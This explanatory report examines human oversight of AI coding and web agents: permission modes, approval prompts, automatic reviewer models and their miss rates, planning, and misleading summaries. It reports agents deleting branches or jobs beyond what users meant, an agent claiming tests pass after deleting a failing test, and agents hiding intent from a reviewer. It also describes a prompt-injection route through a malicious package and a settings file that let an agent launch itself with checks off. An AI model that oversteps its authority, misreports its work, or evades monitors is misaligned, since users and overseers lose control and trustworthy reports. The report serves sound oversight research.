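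Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues reviewed 12 articles in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (2025) and concluded that oversight also requires the power to intervene. They cite an estimate that drivers often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over an automated car. At 65 mph, the car travels almost half a mile in that time. A clear display may help drivers understand the danger sooner, but only once they look up.

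## Applying the principles to AI agents that act for users

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions for a user, such as editing files or using websites. A user who gives an agent a task may not check on it until the work is finished. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, because programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's programming interface.

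### How people work with agents in late 2026

A programmer who uses Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex types a goal in ordinary language, such as "make the checkout page load faster". They may first ask for a plan, which they can approve, edit or send back. The agent then reads files, changes code and runs commands. Some actions need permission, which can come from the programmer, from a rule the programmer wrote, or from a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions. When the agent stops, the programmer reads its summary and perhaps the changed code. Agents that browse websites work in much the same way.

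Much of how AI agents act for users matches Supervisory Control in Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy, where the machine plans, chooses and acts while a person watches and can step in. An agent that asks before every command resembles a lower level from the 1995 navigation experiment, at which the expert system acted only if the person agreed. An agent that runs while the user stays ready to stop it matches the next level up, at which the system acted unless the person objected.

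The match is poorer for goals. An autopilot is given an altitude, which can mean only one thing, whereas a request to an AI agent can be vague. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose user asked it to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program, and copies can exist both on the programmer's computer and on a shared server. The agent picked out branches on the server by their names and issued a command to delete them. The command itself was sound, but the user may have meant only the local copies.

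Users also get most of their information from text the agent wrote. A pilot can check the autopilot against an independent altimeter, but a summary such as "I removed the unused branches" comes from the same agent that removed them. A long task can also involve more actions than anyone has time to review.

An agent is easier to supervise than a car in one respect, because it can usually wait. A user who comes back from lunch to a question from the agent can spend ten minutes working out what has happened while the code stays unchanged. Taking over in time is therefore less of a problem than noticing that something needs attention, except when the agent takes an irreversible action, such as sending an email. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it studied were irreversible, but Claude classified those actions and could not see everything that customers' systems did with its output.

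### Permission settings as modes

Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation lists six settings for Claude Code:

| Mode | What the agent does without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files, but asks before most edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Also edits files in the project folder |
| Plan | Explores and writes a plan, but normally makes no edits until the user approves it |
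| Auto | Takes most actions, after a second model has reviewed the riskier ones |
| Don't ask | Takes only actions that are read-only or approved in advance, and refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Takes almost any action, with no review |

These are modes in Endsley's sense, since the same request can lead to a question in one and a deleted file in another. A status bar always names the current mode in words, as her guidelines recommend. But the label is small and changes quietly, and the same double arrow precedes four of the six names. One of the four is "don't ask", in which the agent refuses anything that needs fresh approval. A hurried user could easily take the name to mean that the agent will do everything without asking.

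The keyboard shortcut for changing modes can also mislead users. Pressing Shift and Tab in plan mode normally leaves that mode, but if a finished plan is waiting for approval, the same keys approve it, so a user who wants to back out could start the work by mistake. The name "default" in the settings file still refers to Manual, although Auto became the starting mode for new sessions on most plans in August 2026, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced. Plan mode also stops blocking edits in a terminal session where the user has made the bypass mode available. This hidden state matters because people choose plan mode to prevent edits.

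Other parts of the design are better. When a plan is ready, each approval option names the mode that will follow, so the user sees the next mode before the change. Auto mode also uses adaptive automation with a simple trigger. If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code starts asking the user again. Students in Montgomery's experiment sometimes didn't notice that a task had come back to them, but here the agent stops and waits for an answer.

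OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls in Codex. The sandbox setting limits what the agent can reach, such as one folder and no network, and the approval policy determines when it must ask. Three sandbox settings and three basic approval policies make nine combinations, not counting network access or the choice of reviewer. That is more to learn than six modes, but the division is clear, and the operating system enforces the sandbox whether or not anyone is paying attention. The sandbox also lets the agent do routine work freely within those limits, in line with Endsley's advice to automate routine tasks first.

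### What approval prompts catch

When an agent asks the user to approve a risky action, it has already decided what to do, and the user only has to say yes. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that, because if 99% of the proposed actions are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them.

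Anthropic got much better evidence from a controlled study of 1,053 testers, hired through a research company for a coding exercise. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The model that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

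The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own database is at stake. People who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which may explain part of the decline. And Anthropic was evaluating a feature it wanted to make the default. But 13.6% is so low that real programmers could be several times as careful and still miss most of the danger.

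The study also found that human review added little to the automatic review. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the model let through, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the model, the share caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. Some commands are evidently hard for both to catch, so neither is a good backup for the other.

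Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users choose their own mode and may keep manual approval for riskier work.

Too many prompts can also lead people to remove the protection altogether. In the same data, a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had permanently allowed any command beginning with "python". Such a rule permits nearly everything, since a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. One settings file allowed the agent to launch a copy of itself with all checks off.

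The programmer Simon Willison thinks automatic review is the better option. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he agrees that people tire of confirming actions, but notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results.

### The arithmetic of approvals

Suppose a programmer gets 200 prompts a day and 1% of the proposed actions are harmful. With N prompts, a harmful share h and a detection rate d, the number of harmful actions that get through is

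N × h × (1 − d)

Here N × h is two a day, or 440 in a year of 220 working days.

| Reviewer | Share caught | Let through per day | Let through per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1.90 | 418 |
| All testers | 13.6% | 1.73 | 380 |
| Auto mode, on real cases of agents going too far | 83% | 0.34 | 75 |
| Auto mode, on the commands in the study | 89% | 0.22 | 48 |
| A nearly perfect reviewer | 99% | 0.02 | 4 |

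The 83% comes from Anthropic's earlier test on 52 actions in which an agent had really exceeded its instructions. These actions are probably harder to recognise than an obviously dangerous command, and the sample is small.

The 1% is an assumption. It is close to the share of requests that OpenAI's automatic reviewer rejected in one snapshot, but some of the rejected requests may have been harmless, and many harmful actions take only a minute to repair. If the true share is 0.1%, every figure in the last two columns falls by a factor of ten, but the average tester would still let through 38 harmful actions a year.

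At the 1% rate, a reviewer would have to catch over 97% of harmful actions to let through no more than one a month. Careful reading might achieve that, but at one minute per prompt it would take three hours and 20 minutes a day. At five seconds per prompt, the review would take 17 minutes a day and would probably be much like what the testers did.

A better arrangement is to have the model review every action and show the programmer only those it flags. Suppose it catches 89% of the two harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of the 198 harmless ones, the rate Anthropic measured on its employees' real traffic. The programmer then gets about 2.6 prompts a day instead of 200, and about two-thirds of them concern a real danger. A programmer who expects most prompts to matter has good reason to read them. The false-alarm rate may be higher among actions that would have needed a prompt, but even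 ten times as many false alarms would leave fewer than ten prompts a day.

Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built a similar system for its own programmers. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. At 200 actions a day, that would leave 20 prompts.

Both agent makers now usually return a rejected action to the agent, which looks for a safer way. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox covered 9,280 of them, and the automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. The agent found another route after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

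The drawback, as with other attention cues, is that the person never sees what the reviewer misses. Some attacks may also be invisible to any reviewer. Willison imagines a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to run an ordinary-looking command before testing, and that command steals the user's data. He prefers to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could cause harm, a limit that does not depend on detecting attacks.

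### Plans as a place for involvement

People seem to take plans more seriously than permission requests. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. A plan comes up once, near the start of the work, and concerns things the user has opinions about. But users may reject a plan because they want something else, or because they discover what they want only when they read it, so the difference does not show that they find the faults in plans.

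*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this kind of involvement with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, while others had to accept it. Independently of that, some checked each action and could approve it, comment on it or choose a different one, while others left the actions to the agent.

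Involvement helped people repair flawed plans and correct mistakes during execution. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, it did not help people trust good plans and results and distrust bad ones. The researchers suggest that the language model's wrong plans sounded plausible enough to mislead people. Involvement also took a lot of mental effort and left people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks their edits made the plan worse.

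The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a weak model by the standards of late 2026, so human corrections may help less now. Plausible plans may well be harder to judge, since a better model makes fewer obvious mistakes. The experiment also gave all three high-risk tasks flawed plans and all three low-risk tasks correct ones, so it is hard to separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of the plan's quality.

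Participants also saw the agent's plan before they had thought of their own. This order misled pilots in Layton and colleagues' flight-planning experiments. Newer designs involve the user more. *Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) presents a system in which a scientist and an agent plan and carry out a task together in a shared document, which also shows who is doing what and how far the work has got. Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI* (2025) includes joint planning, joint work on the task and "action guards", which ask for approval before risky steps. Both are closer to Endsley's principle of involvement than a simple approval prompt, because the user can do some of the work.

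A simple change would be to ask users for their limits before showing them a plan. Someone who has written "don't touch the payment code" can then check the plan against that specific limit.

### Long runs and the questions agents ask

Most users are not away for long. In Anthropic's data, half of Claude Code's turns, the stretches of work between stops, lasted under about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

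People approved less and interrupted more as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but people also have more occasion to interrupt an agent that no longer stops for approval. The data don't measure how often users should have stepped in.

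A long run resembles the queued tasks that Endsley advises against, and Claude Code can lose the user's limits during one. If a user tells the agent "don't push", meaning that it should not send its changes to the shared server, the reviewing model will block attempts to do so. But that model finds the instruction by rereading the conversation. When the conversation gets too long, Claude Code condenses it, and the instruction may disappear. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a permanent rule instead. A list of the limits still in force, always visible on screen, would help users who do not know this.

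An agent can bring the user back into the work by asking questions. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley wanted AI systems to recognise when a situation was beyond them and ask for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason it stopped, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches, which is the kind of decision that the principle of involvement is meant to keep for people.

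Auto mode, by contrast, nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions unless the user's instructions call for them, according to Anthropic's documentation. This suits someone who wants to leave the agent running overnight. But if a designer removes useful questions along with pointless prompts, the user may not think about the task again until it is finished.

### One trip under two designs

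In one task from He and colleagues' experiment, a user had an important meeting "next Wednesday" and wanted a morning flight from London to Amsterdam "tomorrow" and a return flight tomorrow night. If the user types this on a Monday, an agent that follows the words exactly will book flights for Tuesday, which is the wrong day.

Under a poor design, the plan reads "search for flights, book the best option, confirm". The agent then asks permission to open each website and submit each search form. After 40 prompts that all look alike, it asks permission to submit a form on the airline's site, without saying that this form pays for the ticket. The user clicks yes again and gets a message that the trip is booked, though none of the 41 prompts mentioned the day of the flight.

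A better design would let the agent search without asking permission, because searching is free and changes nothing. Before starting, the agent would point out that the meeting is on a Wednesday and the flights are on a Tuesday, and ask which day the user wants. The user would also set limits, such as arriving by ten, spending no more than £250 and not flying from Luton. These limits would stay on the screen while the agent worked.

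The agent would then offer three flights, with prices, baggage and refund terms, and say what it could not find out. Payment would have its own screen, which would look different from every other prompt and show the weekday, airports and total copied from the airline's checkout page. Afterwards, the user would see the airline's confirmation instead of the agent's description of it.

The user now makes three decisions, about the day, the flight and the payment, and has a reason to think about each. This still takes a few minutes, and the user can't see the flights the agent left off its list of three. Someone who flies the route every week might sensibly approve the whole trip in advance, up to a set price.

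Actual products do not always divide decisions this way. Under Codex's automatic review, OpenAI lets the reviewing model decide whether the agent may open a new website, but the user must still approve each app before the agent can control it on their computer. This sorts actions partly by the tool the agent uses. The traveller would care more about whether the agent is looking at a flight or buying it, and both can happen on the same website.

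### When the agent's account is wrong

Even the better design can fail if the information on the screen is false or misleading. For example, an agent can truthfully report that "all tests pass" when it has deleted the failing test instead of fixing the program. The actions that auto mode blocks by default include deleting or disabling a test that guards a program's security.

Fluent language makes such gaps harder to spot. Endsley pointed out in 2023 that a chatbot answers in the same confident tone whether its information is good or bad, and leaves out cues such as the source, its age and any conflicting data. She called it an irony of AI that the more naturally a system communicates, the harder it is for people to judge how far to trust it. Agents can now attach sources and test results to what they write, which helps, but they still choose which ones to include.

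Anthropic uses a separate model to review Claude's actions. This reviewer receives the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes, but not Claude's explanations, because they could persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the reviewer did worse at catching agents that went too far. Human users, by contrast, tend to read mainly the explanations and seldom the actions.

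The reviewing model can also miss misbehavior. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent deliberately hiding its intentions could submit a request that looked harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of leading models, that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

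Transparency therefore has to include information that the agent did not write. A programmer can check a list of changed lines produced by a separate program and rerun the original tests. An activity log records which commands ran and who approved them. It supports the first level of situation awareness, perceiving what happened, and is hard to dispute. It helps much less with understanding, because users can miss the one entry that matters among a thousand correct ones, and they then return to the agent's summary for an explanation. Codex can export a detailed log of this kind, but OpenAI leaves the export off by default.

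Linking each claim in the summary to its evidence would help. "All tests pass" could link to the test results, with a notice that the agent had changed two of the tests. The user would still have to follow the link, but could then judge in a few seconds how far to trust the claim.

### When the agent is better than its overseer

Endsley's 2023 paper starts from the premise that AI systems "will not take over functions and tasks completely". In her view, they lacked common sense and a grasp of cause and effect and struggled with unfamiliar situations, so people would have to make up for these weaknesses. In July 2025, *Magentic-UI* similarly justified human involvement on the grounds that agents still performed below human level in most domains.

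For a growing number of functions, that premise no longer holds. Anthropic describes how engineers at Nuro leave agents running research overnight and find finished changes ready for review in the morning. At Adobe, agents build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries before an engineer sees them. The model did far better than people even at reviewing dangerous commands. Bainbridge's doubts about human supervision of automated decisions apply here too.

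Some of Endsley's other ironies have become more relevant as a result. She argued that more capable AI is harder to understand and leaves people less able to compensate for its faults, extending her automation conundrum. Both claims can hold even if the AI is intelligent. But if the overseer is worse at the task than the agent, catching its technical mistakes can no longer be the reason to involve them.

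A stronger reason is that the user knows what they want. In another case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to somebody else. A more capable agent will guess better, but it may still need information that only the user has.

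An agent may be able to do a task well and still lack permission to do it. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its reviewing model had let through, it found that the model had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. Anthropic now requires a user who wants to lift a block to name the particular danger, such as the branch whose history the agent will overwrite. "You can force-push" is too vague. This involves users better than a yes button does, because they have to work out for themselves what they are authorising.

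The remaining reason is accountability, which also mattered to Billings, and companies can easily abuse it. A programmer who clicks yes to 200 actions in a day is formally responsible for all of them but has had a real part in very few. If one of them deletes a customer's data, the company can blame the programmer, who had little control over it. It is fairer to hold people responsible for decisions they had the time and information to make, such as which data the agent may use and whether to release its work.

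The case for less involvement is also strong. People slow the agent down, and some of their corrections make the work worse, as He and colleagues found even with a weak model. Anthropic reports that among its staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The models and the product improved over the same months, so fewer interventions may not have caused the higher success rate, but the two can occur together.

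Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents will eventually deserve the same permissions as employees. A good manager agrees on the goal with an employee, sets a budget, reserves a few decisions and examines the result, rather than approving every command the employee types. For an agent that is better than its user at the work, this seems more sensible than step-by-step approval, provided the limits hold when nobody is watching.

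Examining the result may be the hardest of these to keep up. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. But a programmer who has left both the coding and the routine checking to machines will have little practice at either, and none of these studies measured how well that programmer would review such changes.
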